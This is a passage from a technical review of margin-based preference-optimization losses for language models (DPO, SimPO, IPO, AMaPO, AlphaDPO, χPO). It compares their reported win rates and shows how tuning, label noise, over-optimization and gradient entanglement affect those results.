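| γ-PO on SimPO | Mistral-Instruct | 22.5% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| γ-PO on SimPO | Gemma 2 9B | 67.8% | 70.9% | 72.0% |
| γ-PO on SimPO | Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 33.3% | 39.0% |
| AMaPO | Llama-3-Base | 18.2% | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| AMaPO | Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% | 46.1% |
| AMaPO | Mistral-Base | 15.1% | 21.5% | 24.3% |
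| AMaPO | Mistral-Instruct | 26.8% | 32.1% | 34.5% |

The gains over SimPO range from 1.0 to 5.7 points, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.1 to 1.6 points. Gains in all twelve comparisons would be unlikely if the methods made no difference and the comparisons were unbiased. But the baselines vary a lot between papers. DPO on Mistral-Instruct scored 20.3%, 22.5% and 26.8%, a wider spread than any gain in the table. Differences in preference labels explain part of this, and Sun and colleagues found that the scores depend on the version of the evaluation software. AMaPO's DPO and SimPO figures match those in the original SimPO paper exactly, so Deng and colleagues may have reused them instead of retraining the baselines.

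Tuning may account for some of the gains. On Mistral-Instruct, AlphaDPO and γ-PO both used an average margin of 0.15, but the search range for SimPO in both papers started at 0.3. In the original SimPO search, the best margin was 0.3, the lowest value tried, so SimPO might have done better at 0.15. In the AlphaDPO paper, the listed β range for SimPO stopped at 8, while AlphaDPO used 10 on Gemma 2 and on Llama with the new labels.

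γ-PO's results are especially hard to attribute to its margins. On Llama, Gemma 2 and Qwen, its settings for β and γ₀ were within SimPO's search range, so SimPO had nearly the same loss available. On Qwen, the gain was still 5.7 points, and another add-on in the same comparison raised SimPO by 5.5. Applied to DPO, γ-PO raised Qwen's Arena-Hard score from 54.3% to 68.4%. A weak baseline or variation between training runs seems a more likely cause than margins that differ by at most a tenth.

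AMaPO changes the weights far more, so its results are a better test of whether harder pairs need larger margins, but they depend heavily on the model. AMaPO sets the margin to zero for pairs above the mean. Giving every pair a margin instead lowered the win rate from 26.3% to 22.3% on Llama-3-Base but raised it from 46.1% to 48.6% on Llama-3-Instruct, the best result in that ablation. Removing both the normalization and the exponential lowered the win rate to 20.7% on Llama-3-Base and raised it to 47.2% on Llama-3-Instruct. Some of AMaPO's advantage over SimPO on the Base models also depends on the length correction. AMaPO's answers were shorter, and without the correction its win rate was 1.1 points higher than SimPO's on Llama-3-Base and 0.2 points lower on Mistral-Base.

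The number of pairs used to compute the mean acts as a hidden hyperparameter. With the number of updates held constant, AMaPO's win rate on Llama-3-Base fell from 27.9% with 16 pairs to 26.4% with the default 32 and 22.1% with 64. At 64 pairs, its lead over SimPO almost disappears, although Deng and colleagues describe the method as robust to this choice.

Deng and colleagues also tested AlphaDPO. On the Instruct models it nearly tied with SimPO, scoring 46.6% on Llama and 34.2% on Mistral. On the Base models it scored 21.7% and 17.2%, both below SimPO. The original AlphaDPO experiments covered only Instruct models, so the method's advantage may not extend to models with less prior training.

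The two rules differ even less in ranking accuracy. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a model assigns a higher likelihood to the better of two subtly different responses, AMaPO averaged 58.6% against AlphaDPO's 58.2% on Llama-3-Base, and 58.1% against 58.4% on Mistral-Base. SimPO scored 56.9% and 56.5%, so the two opposite rules improved on it by almost the same amount. This suggests that giving badly ranked pairs larger margins, as AMaPO does, is not the key to correcting rankings. AMaPO's largest lead over AlphaDPO was 1.5 points, on Llama-3-Instruct.

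### When the model sets its own target

A margin computed from the trained model changes with every update. If gradients flow through it, training can reduce the loss by lowering the margin instead of widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. In AlphaDPO, lowering the margin means moving the model back towards the rejected response. When Wu and colleagues let gradients flow through the margin, the win rate fell from 58.7% to 2.7% on Llama with the new labels, and from 32.3% to 27.2% on Mistral-Instruct.

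Judging from the formulas, the damage can be so severe probably because the margin can grow faster than the gap. Raising the total log-probability of a 50-token preferred response by 1 raises SimPO's averaged gap by β/50, but it raises M by β before normalization. When the margin grows faster, the gradient pushes the model away from the preferred response.

Treating the margin as a constant removes that incentive, but each update still changes the model used to compute the next margin. Under AlphaDPO, widening a pair's gap raises its margin, which keeps up the pressure to widen the gap further. Subtracting the mean limits this loop by keeping the average margin at γ, and a small α limits it by normally making the margin grow more slowly than the gap. γ-PO limits the loop more tightly by fixing the total of the margins and keeping each one within a narrow range.

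In AMaPO, the target moves with the whole batch. As training widens the gaps, the mean rises, and some pairs remain below it however well the model ranks them. With β = 3, a pair one standard deviation below the mean has a margin of 4.9 when the mean is 0.5 and 22.2 when the mean is 2. To meet the larger margin, the winner's typical token would have to be about 1,600 times as probable as the loser's. The weight is already close to 1 at the smaller margin, so the larger one barely changes a single update. The larger effect is that pairs below the mean keep receiving strong updates even after the model ranks them correctly. Meng and colleagues' experiments with large fixed margins suggest that such updates can eventually lower win rates.

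Fixing the adjustment before training avoids the loop. MADPO does this with its frozen reward model. *SP^2DPO* (2026) gives each pair its own β, computed in advance from a semantic analysis of the pair, and contrasts this with AlphaDPO's shifting margins. However, a fixed adjustment cannot respond when the model has already learned a pair, or when one that looked easy turns out to be hard.

### Wrong labels that look like hard pairs

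A pair with the wrong label looks like a pair the model has yet to learn, since in both cases the model favours the recorded loser. Suppose such a pair has u = −1 in the batch from the worked example, three standard deviations below the mean. A fixed margin of 0.6 gives it a weight of 0.83, about twice the weight of the cleaning pair. AMaPO gives it a weight of almost exactly 1, nearly four times the weight it gives the cleaning pair. AlphaDPO lowers the pair's margin to 0, which reduces its weight to 0.73. This limits the damage if the label is wrong, but slows the correction of a real mistake if the label is right.

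Sun and colleagues tested this problem by randomly flipping 10% or 20% of the labels for Mistral-Instruct. The table shows the average of the two AlpacaEval 2 win rates and the Arena-Hard win rate. Label smoothing here means training as if a small fixed share of the labels were wrong.

| Labels flipped | SimPO | SimPO with label smoothing | γ-PO on SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 27.1% | 29.0% |
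| 10% | 24.9% | 25.9% | 26.3% |
| 20% | 23.1% | 24.1% | 24.7% |

γ-PO scored highest at every noise level, but its lead over SimPO shrank from 2.1 points with the original labels to 1.4 and 1.6 with flipped ones. A method that worked by resisting wrong labels should gain more as errors increase, as label smoothing did.

Sun and colleagues also present γ-PO as a form of label smoothing that is strongest for ambiguous pairs, but their derivation, which equates the values of the two losses, has a sign problem. Lowering the margin of a near-tie that the model ranks correctly reduces its loss, while smoothing its label increases the loss, so matching the two would require a negative amount of smoothing.

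MADPO reduces the weight of wrong labels only when its reward model contradicts them by less than a threshold τ. With c near 4, the weight is 0.32 when the reward model scores the recorded loser 0.5 points above the winner, and below 0.001 when the gap is 3 points. Once the gap reaches τ, the weight returns to 1, so the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly count as much as they do in plain DPO.

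Rho included this cutoff to keep the weight from growing exponentially, and tested it by flipping labels on 30% of the training pairs, all with large reward gaps. The gradients grew by orders of magnitude without the cutoff, but stayed close to DPO's with it. This shows that the cutoff keeps training numerically stable, but the model still learns from each wrong label at full weight. The reward model may also miss such errors in practice, because it learns from the same labels.

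## Win rates with no margin, a fixed margin and a graded one

SimPO and IPO differ from plain DPO in more than the margin, so comparing their win rates with DPO's doesn't isolate the margin's effect. ODPO changes only the margin, but Amini and colleagues didn't compare it with DPO plus a constant margin. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu and colleagues kept DPO's implicit reward and training data fixed and varied only how the strength of a preference enters the loss.

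### Six versions of the DPO loss

They trained Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs with β = 0.1, using six random seeds for the smaller model. The first version of the loss was plain DPO, and the second subtracted a constant margin of 1. The third subtracted the difference between the two responses' UltraFeedback scores, which is ODPO with the plain difference as its offset. The fourth used no margin and instead multiplied each pair's loss by that difference.

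The last two versions infer margins from judgments about which of two preferences is stronger. For example, a judge might compare the cleaning-product pair with the news-summary pair and decide that the first preference is stronger. The loss is then

loss = −log σ(u_strong − u_weak)

The cleaning pair's margin is the summary pair's current gap, u_weak. The method computes u_weak from a slowly updated copy of the model and limits it to between 0 and 10. It treats u_weak as a constant, so only the stronger pair gets an update. In the main experiments, Chittepu and colleagues used the UltraFeedback scores to judge which pair was stronger, then discarded the scores.

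The random version pairs preferences at random, so a preference stronger than 90% of the others gets an update in about 90% of its comparisons, and one stronger than 10% gets an update in only about 10%. The balanced version compares every preference with two weaker ones, so weak preferences get as many updates as strong ones.

The table shows the results for the 3B model. The judge for the win rate over plain DPO was UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback.

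| Version | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate over plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| Constant margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Score difference as margin | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Loss multiplied by score difference | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Inferred margin, balanced | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Inferred margin, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

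The constant margin made little difference. The graded margin did much better with UltraRM as the judge, but UltraRM was trained on the same dataset that supplied the margins, and its judgments matched GPT-4.1-mini's on only 69% of 512 prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, the graded margin beat plain DPO by 0.7 points, with a confidence interval of about ±0.7 on each win rate. The 8B results were similar, at 11.2% with the graded margin and 10.4% without.

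Only the random version clearly beat plain DPO on both measures, and it did so on the 8B model too, with 14.6% on AlpacaEval 2. However, it also trained on twice as many examples. To check whether this explained the result, Chittepu and colleagues trained the simpler versions for a second pass:

| Version | Win rate over plain DPO, one pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant margin of 1 | 54.9% | 57.6% |
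| Score difference as margin | 61.3% | 56.1% |
| Loss multiplied by score difference | 53.7% | 59.5% |

None of the three simpler versions reached 62.4% after a second pass, so the extra training probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But the second pass reversed their order, moving the graded margin from first to last. Its lead over the fixed margin depends on stopping after one pass.

The extra training matters more in a test with only 7,500 pairs. With as many strength comparisons as pairs, the random version won 57% of the time against plain DPO, the graded margin 60% and the constant margin 56%. The random version's win rate rose to 71% with twice as many comparisons and 77% with four times as many. Chittepu and colleagues present the 17-point lead over the graded margin as a benefit for small datasets, but they don't report longer runs of the other losses on this subset.

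The strongest evidence for a graded margin comes from another small experiment, which used 5,000 preferences from UltraFeedback and had GPT-4.1-mini judge which were stronger. The length-controlled win rate was 7.7% for plain DPO, 8.4% with the constant margin, 10.4% with the score difference as the margin and 11.1% with the random version. The graded margin's gain of 2.7 points over plain DPO is larger than the confidence intervals allow for, but the score-difference and random versions are too close to separate. The experiment did not test a constant margin as large as the average score difference, so it is unclear whether the grading mattered or only the size of the margin.

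### Weak pairs against strong pairs

The balanced version's 80% accuracy came from pairs with small score differences, and its accuracy fell on pairs with large ones. It also scored lower than plain DPO, 69.8% against 75.9%, on the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs for testing reward models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that it overfits to noisy, weak preferences, which hurts the responses it writes. Choosing correctly between two nearly equal news summaries counts as much towards accuracy as rejecting dangerous cleaning advice, although rejecting the advice matters far more to a user.

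Their theoretical explanation is a bound on the error of a linear reward model. One term in the bound grows with √(Σ 1/m_i²), where m_i is the margin of pair i. A pair with a margin of 0.1 adds 100 times as much to the sum as a pair with a margin of 1, so a dataset with many small-margin pairs has a looser bound. Larger margins shrink this term but increase the training loss, which is another term in the bound. The bound doesn't help to decide whether to use a margin at all, because the first term is infinite when margins are zero.

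The noise tests complicate this explanation. When Chittepu and colleagues randomly flipped up to half of the strength comparisons, the balanced version's accuracy rose slightly. With half of them flipped, the labels no longer indicate which of the two preferences is stronger, so the high accuracy can't depend on that information. The random version's win rate, however, fell as the noise increased. In a more realistic test, where close comparisons were the most likely to be wrong, the random version's win rate stayed between 56% and 59% at all noise levels. Chittepu and colleagues call this robust, but it is well below the 62.4% without noise.

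A graded margin also does little to make the model's implicit reward gaps track the score differences. The correlation between them was 0.29 with plain DPO and 0.34 with the score differences as margins. One would expect this, because an offset sets a threshold for the reward gap to exceed rather than a target for it to match.

### Margins in reward models

Developers have also used graded margins to train separate reward models. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin based on the annotators' grades. According to Chittepu and colleagues, this made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with clearly different responses. In HelpSteer2-Preference (2025), Wang and colleagues got better results by multiplying the loss by the grade instead.

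The two approaches weight the pairs very differently. The cleaning pair has a score difference of 8, and the summary pair has a difference of 0.5. At u = 0, subtracting the score difference gives them gradient weights of nearly 1 and 0.62, a ratio of 1.6. Multiplying the loss by the score difference gives weights of 4 and 0.25, a ratio of 16.

The DPO experiments partly match Wang and colleagues' findings. With 5,000 pairs, multiplying the loss gave 64.0% accuracy, and subtracting a margin gave 61.3%. But the model trained with the margin wrote better responses, with a length-controlled win rate of 10.4% against 8.1%. A reward model only has to rank existing responses, so results from reward models may not be much help in predicting which loss produces better writing.

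### SimPO's lead over DPO and IPO

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other training methods. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates for the three losses most relevant here.

| Setup | DPO, length-controlled | IPO, length-controlled | SimPO, length-controlled | DPO, raw | IPO, raw | SimPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1% | 11.8% | 21.5% | 12.5% | 9.4% | 20.8% |
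| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8% | 20.3% | 32.1% | 24.9% | 20.3% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2% | 14.4% | 22.0% | 15.5% | 14.2% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3% | 35.6% | 44.7% | 37.9% | 35.6% | 40.5% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, new labels | 48.2% | 46.8% | 53.7% | 47.5% | 42.4% | 47.5% |

On the length-controlled measure, SimPO leads DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, and IPO comes last in every row. The ranking is less consistent on Arena-Hard. With Llama-3-Base, IPO scored 17.8% and DPO 15.9%. With the new labels, DPO scored 35.2%, IPO 36.6% and SimPO 36.5%.

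With the new labels, DPO and SimPO had the same raw win rate, so SimPO's 5.5-point lead comes entirely from the length correction. SimPO's answers averaged 1,777 characters, compared with 2,000 for DPO. Shorter answers of equal quality are an advantage, but a different one from better content. But on Mistral-Base, SimPO's answers were about a quarter longer than DPO's, and the correction reduced SimPO's lead from 8.3 points to 6.4.

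The better labels raised IPO's length-controlled win rate by 11.2 points, more than they raised DPO's or SimPO's.

Meng and colleagues also added length normalization and γ to DPO separately. Together with the γ = 0 ablation, these runs help distinguish the effects of SimPO's components.

| Loss | Reference term | Length normalization | γ | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
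| DPO | yes | no | no | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with γ | yes | no | yes | 15.2% | 23.0% |
| Length-normalized DPO | yes | yes | no | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | no | yes | no | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO | no | yes | yes | 21.5% | 32.1% |

On Mistral-Base, length normalization alone brought DPO within half a point of SimPO. Adding γ to SimPO with γ = 0 gained 4.7 points, and adding the reference term instead gained 4.2. Either term seems to be enough, which fits the suggestion in *RainbowPO* that γ substitutes for a reference model. γ explains most of SimPO's lead only if the reference model has already been dropped.

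On Mistral-Instruct, where γ contributed little, adding the reference term to SimPO with γ = 0 lowered the win rate by 9.2 points, and length normalization made DPO worse. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference from Mistral-Base to the preference pairs, which have a strong length bias in Mistral-Base but winners and losers of similar length in Mistral-Instruct.

### Adding one component at a time

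In *RainbowPO*, Zhao and colleagues tested the components on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two judges, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. They started from a tuned version of DPO, trained for three passes over the data. The table shows how each change affected the AlpacaEval 2 win rates, in percentage points.

| Change | GPT-4, length-controlled | GPT-4, raw | Llama 3 70B, length-controlled | Llama 3 70B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
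| Fixed margin added to DPO | −0.2 | −2.4 | +1.2 | −1.6 |
| IPO's squared loss instead of the logistic | −2.4 | −3.2 | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| Length normalization added to DPO | +2.4 | +0.1 | +3.6 | +1.0 |
| Fixed margin added to length-normalized DPO | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.4 | +0.8 |

The win rates judged by GPT-4 had standard deviations of about 0.8 points for the length-controlled rate and 1.5 for the raw rate, so many of these changes could be due to chance. Of the changes in the table, only length normalization improved all four measures. The fixed margin lowered the average of the four, with or without length normalization.

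Zhao and colleagues also compared the complete methods after one pass and after three, adjusting the hyperparameters for the longer runs. SimPO's lead over DPO was:

| Measure | One pass | Three passes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, length-controlled | 10.0 points | 4.8 points |
| GPT-4, raw | 3.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Llama 3 70B, length-controlled | 6.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Llama 3 70B, raw | 0.2 points | −1.7 points |

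The extra passes helped DPO but hardly helped SimPO. Even after one pass, the same two models were either 10 points apart or practically tied, depending on the judge and the length correction.

### The same losses with a wider search

Researchers who propose a loss have a reason to tune it well and may tune its competitors less thoroughly. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight losses, trying at least six values of β for each and, in most cases, several learning rates. One of their setups closely matches Llama-3-Base in the SimPO paper. For it, they started from the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned it on the same chat dataset and then trained it on UltraFeedback.

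| Loss | Win rate in the SimPO paper | Lowest β tried there | Win rate with the wider search | Best β in the wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 0.01 | 26.8% | 0.003 |
| IPO (β is τ) | 14.4% | 0.01 | 28.2% | 0.001 |
| SimPO | 22.0% | 2.0 | 27.7% | 1.0 |

All three best values lie outside the range that Meng and colleagues searched. IPO's best τ was a tenth of the lowest they tried, and IPO gained the most. The newer base model probably accounts for part of the general rise, but it can't easily explain why IPO moved from last to first. The remaining differences are small compared with the standard deviations of about 0.8 points.

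The comparison slightly disadvantages SimPO, because Gorbatovski and colleagues tried only one learning rate for it in this setup and kept γ/β at 0.5. They did search over γ on Mistral 7B, where IPO had the best length-controlled win rate and SimPO had the best Arena-Hard score. On Llama 3.2 3B, DPO scored 11.4%, IPO 11.2% and SimPO 10.6%. On summaries of Reddit posts, all three won between 91% and 92% of comparisons, so there was little room for the methods to differ.

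DPO and IPO may have ended up so close because, at their best settings, each loss pushes nearly all pairs about equally hard. With τ = 0.001, IPO's target is h = 500, so a pair that has reached h = 50 still gets 90% of its initial push. With β = 0.003, the same gap gives DPO a u of only 0.15 and a gradient weight of 0.46, barely below the initial 0.5. The differences in the losses' shapes beyond the required gap therefore have almost no effect.

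The study also found a larger difference, unrelated to margins. On the 8B model, the four losses that use the gap between the winning and losing responses averaged 5.1 points higher than four losses that score the two responses separately.

Chittepu and colleagues used β = 0.1 for every version, on the same preference dataset and two base models for which Gorbatovski and colleagues found best β values of 0.01 and 0.003. While gaps are small, a margin weakens the regularization towards the reference model. By the earlier approximation, a margin of 3 at β = 0.1 acts like plain DPO with a β of about 0.009. The graded margins may therefore have helped partly by compensating for a β that was too high.

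The absolute win rates support this suspicion. Plain DPO on the 8B model scored 10.4% in the experiments with β = 0.1. Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuned DPO scored 23.4% when they also used UltraFeedback for the initial fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues tuned β before adding a fixed margin and found no benefit from the margin. A fair test of a graded margin would tune β separately with and without the margin.

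### Tuning, judges and noise

The learning rate can matter more than the loss. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates and also measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 26.0% | 78.5% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% |
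| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% |

Changing the learning rate changed the win rate by 15 points, more than twice SimPO's largest lead over DPO in the main comparison. The highest win rate also came with a 21-point drop in mathematics, which a chat benchmark doesn't show.

Gemma 2 9B was much less sensitive to the learning rate. SimPO scored between 71.0% and 72.4% at three learning rates, against 67.8% for DPO, so its lead doesn't depend on choosing one particular rate. On Arena-Hard the two methods scored about the same, with SimPO at 58.3% to 59.1% and DPO at 58.9%. The model rose from 36th to 25th place in user voting on Chatbot Arena after SimPO training, but Meng and colleagues submitted no DPO version for comparison.

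Mathematics problems avoid the need for a judge, because a program can check the answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on pairs of worked solutions and averaged their success rates over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.2% | 30.2% | 30.0% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.0% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 31.5% |

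SimPO was about 1.3 points behind DPO at both sizes, while the standard deviation across four seeds was at most 0.4 points. The search here included several values of γ/β. The best was 0.8 for the smaller model and 0.05 for the larger one, which requires the winner's typical token to be only 5% more probable than the loser's. A large fixed margin is therefore not always needed for good results, even within SimPO.

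Tuning is a bigger problem than chance in most of these comparisons. With 805 prompts, a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate has a standard deviation of about 1 to 1.4 points, so SimPO's leads of 4 to 6 points in the original paper are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. But in the closest match to one of those setups, the wider search cut SimPO's lead over DPO from 3.8 points to 0.8 and put it 0.5 points behind IPO, which it had led by 7.6.

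For graded margins, noise matters more because the reported gains are smaller. The 0.7-point gain over plain DPO on the full UltraFeedback dataset equals about five of the 805 prompts. The 2.7-point gain with 5,000 pairs is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from a single value of β and hasn't been separated from the effect of the margin's average size. ODPO's direct comparisons with DPO on summaries used 100 prompts each, too few to detect a gain of either size.

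## Overfitting and falling likelihoods

In papers on preference training, "overfitting" refers to three different problems. First, the gap u can keep growing on the training pairs long after the model ranks them correctly. Second, the quality of the model's own responses can fall as training continues, which is called over-optimization. Third, the winning responses can become less likely even while the gap widens. These problems often appear together, but a margin doesn't affect them all in the same way.

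### Gaps that keep growing

When every label for a pair favors the same response, only a regression target gives the gap between the two responses a finite value to settle at. A margin or an offset only changes how quickly the pair's gradient shrinks as the gap grows. In Agarwal and colleagues' summarization runs, the average gap ended far wider with the logistic loss than with the squared loss.

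Statistics from the training pairs are a poor guide to the quality of the model's output. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compared reward accuracy with win rates across many runs of DPO, IPO and SLiC, and found almost no relation for DPO or SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size.

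### Quality that peaks early

The same experiments are the broadest test of over-optimization. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each of the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. All three losses used DPO's gap u. IPO pulls u toward 1, while SLiC's hinge loss penalizes u only when it is below 1.

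With every loss, the win rate rose at first as the model moved away from its reference, then fell. When the KL penalty was weak, most runs did best after a quarter of the data, then declined. Each model trained on each pair only once, so repetition can't have caused the decline.

The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference and began to over-optimize almost immediately, while the largest model was much more robust to over-optimization. At the same β, IPO stayed closer to the reference than the other two losses, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimization.

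A formula from earlier work on separate reward models fitted the results well:

win rate ≈ d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here a and b are fitted constants, and the curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the logarithm probably has no special significance.

IPO's results are evidence for a regression target, but they don't isolate its effect. Switching from the logistic to the squared loss changes the whole loss curve, and equal values of β don't regularize the two losses equally. SLiC's hinge loss also has a stopping point, at u = 1, yet SLiC over-optimized about as much as DPO. At a low β that point is very far away. When β = 0.01, h must reach 100. IPO's target is just as far, but the gradient of its loss shrinks steadily as h approaches the target, while the hinge loss's gradient stays constant.

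In the same study, Rafailov and colleagues also ran a cleaner test of an offset, adding Park and colleagues' length offset to DPO with the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Length-corrected win rates improved, but over-optimization remained and may have worsened. This offset only discourages long answers, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from offsets based on quality.

### Why winners become less likely

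A DPO update would raise the winner's probability and lower the loser's if the two could move independently. They can't, because both depend on the same model parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call the result gradient entanglement. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the winner's and the loser's log-probabilities. After a small update with learning rate η, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

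winner: C · (‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

loser: C · (g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

where C = ηβ · σ(m − u). The product g_w·g_l measures how much an update that raises one response also raises the other. Subtracting the second line from the first gives C · ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so the gap widens or stays the same. But the winner becomes less likely whenever g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². If g_w·g_l is instead larger than ‖g_l‖², both responses become more likely.

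Suppose that for the example pair, with u = 0.5 and h = 5, ‖g_w‖² is 4, ‖g_l‖² is 9 and g_w·g_l is 5. Let ηβ be 0.1 for the logistic losses. One update then has these effects:

| Loss | Gradient weight | Change in winner's log-probability | Change in loser's log-probability | Change in h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.378 | −0.038 | −0.151 | +0.113 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 0.622 | −0.062 | −0.249 | +0.187 |
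| ODPO, offset of −0.69 | 0.233 | −0.023 | −0.093 | +0.070 |
| IPO, target of h = 5 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both responses become less likely under the three logistic losses, but the rejected response's likelihood falls faster, so the gap widens and the loss decreases. The margin makes both likelihoods fall 65% faster, but it can't change the direction of either because it affects only the shared factor C. Yuan and colleagues' general formula gives the same result for SimPO's γ.

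A margin also prolongs the fall in likelihood. In this example, the winner's log-probability drops by a third of a unit for every unit that h gains. A margin of 1 delays the decline of the gradient weight by one unit of u, or 10 units of h at β = 0.1. If the gradients kept the same proportions, the winner would lose another 3.3 units of log-probability over those 10 units, making it 28 times less likely. IPO stops at its target of h = 5, and if other pairs pushed h higher, its update would make both responses more likely again.

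DPO is especially prone to lowering the likelihood of the preferred response when the two responses share many words. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", DPO made the correct one more likely. When both continued with the same words, the correct response became less likely, and its likelihood fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for the two sentiment words pointed in opposing directions, while those for the shared words were very similar.

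They also trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries. Winners and losers both became less likely under DPO and R-DPO, and their average log-probabilities per token fell under SimPO and IPO. Winners became more likely under losses with an extra term that directly rewards their likelihood. SLiC-HF has such a term and also requires a fixed gap, so requiring a gap doesn't always make winners less likely. These runs compare whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of γ. The direct evidence on γ comes from Meng and colleagues' series of SimPO models, in which the winners' likelihood fell as γ rose.

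Unlike a margin, changing the balance between the two gradients can make the winner's likelihood rise while the loser's falls. SimPO changes the balance when the responses differ in length, because it divides each response's log-likelihood by its length. With the gradients above, a 50-token winner and a 40-token loser would both become less likely, but a 40-token winner paired with a 60-token loser would become more likely. Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its own size. This would give the winner's gradient 1.5 times the weight of the loser's, enough to raise the winner's likelihood while the loser's still fell.

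Some decline in the winners' likelihood may be harmless. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the winning responses first, so they are already typical of its output. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the winners' average log-ratio is then roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which starts at zero and can only fall as the model changes. In their experiments, win rates improved early in this decline and worsened later. The decline is harder to justify when the winners are close to ideal, such as correct solutions written by people.

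When responses in the preference data lose probability, other responses must gain it. Rafailov and colleagues built a small decision tree in which each path represented a response and trained a model on a single preference between two paths. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the preference data, although the amounts varied between runs.

### Moving the reference model

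Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, trace over-optimization to the logistic loss, which loses its curvature as u grows. They suggest that this makes it hard for a model to recover once its winners have started to lose probability. They therefore update the reference during training, either by blending the current model into it at every step (a soft update) or by replacing it with the current model at fixed intervals (a hard update).

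A hard update resets every pair's u to zero and its gradient weight to one half. For the example pair, the margin already inside DPO rises from −1 to −0.5, an increase equal to the pair's current u. The update therefore adds an offset of 0.5 and renews the push on a pair the model was already separating. Pairs with wider gaps get larger increases, as in AlphaDPO. Under IPO, each hard update sets a new target measured from the current model, so the total gap no longer has a limit.

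These updates improved the trade-off between quality and divergence for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, which suggests that a renewed push is not enough to cause over-optimization. When GPT-4 scored responses to 150 dialogue prompts, models with moving references did about as well as those with fixed references at low KL and better at high KL. But updating too often made results worse. On Reddit summaries, a model trained with a hard update every 512 steps won 47.4% of comparisons with DPO and lost 42.0%, while one trained with an update every 64 steps won only 30.4% and lost 59.6%.

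The reported benchmark gains are less convincing. With Llama-3-Base, hard updates raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 18.2% to 27.7%, and soft updates raised IPO's from 14.4% to 29.5%. But Gorbatovski and colleagues took the baseline scores from the SimPO paper. They later ran a comparison on the slightly newer Llama 3.1 with a wider search over β. There, both losses came within 1.3 points of the scores reported with updates, even though the reference was fixed. Better tuning could therefore account for most of the gain.

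### A stronger penalty than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty itself is too weak. Suppose the reward estimated from the data is one point too high for a response the reference model rarely produces. At β = 0.1, the best model under the KL penalty then makes that response about 22,000 times too likely relative to the others. Such errors are most likely for these rare responses, because the data contain few examples of them.

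χ²-preference optimization (χPO) adds a penalty based on the χ² divergence. This penalty grows with the ratio z = π_θ/π_ref, while the KL penalty grows only with log z. The loss keeps DPO's form but replaces log z with z + log z. If β is 0.1 and the loser's probability stays at its reference value, DPO has to make the winner 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference to reach u = 1, while χPO has to make it only 8.8 times as likely. χPO also clips the gap, so a pair stops affecting the model once its gap exceeds a set limit.

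Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that χPO can do nearly as well as any model whose responses the data cover well, a guarantee that DPO lacks. In one constructed example, DPO's error shrinks only as 1/log n with the number of preference pairs n, even with the best β, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n. They also show that adding a supervised loss on the reference model's responses to DPO doesn't close this gap without further assumptions.

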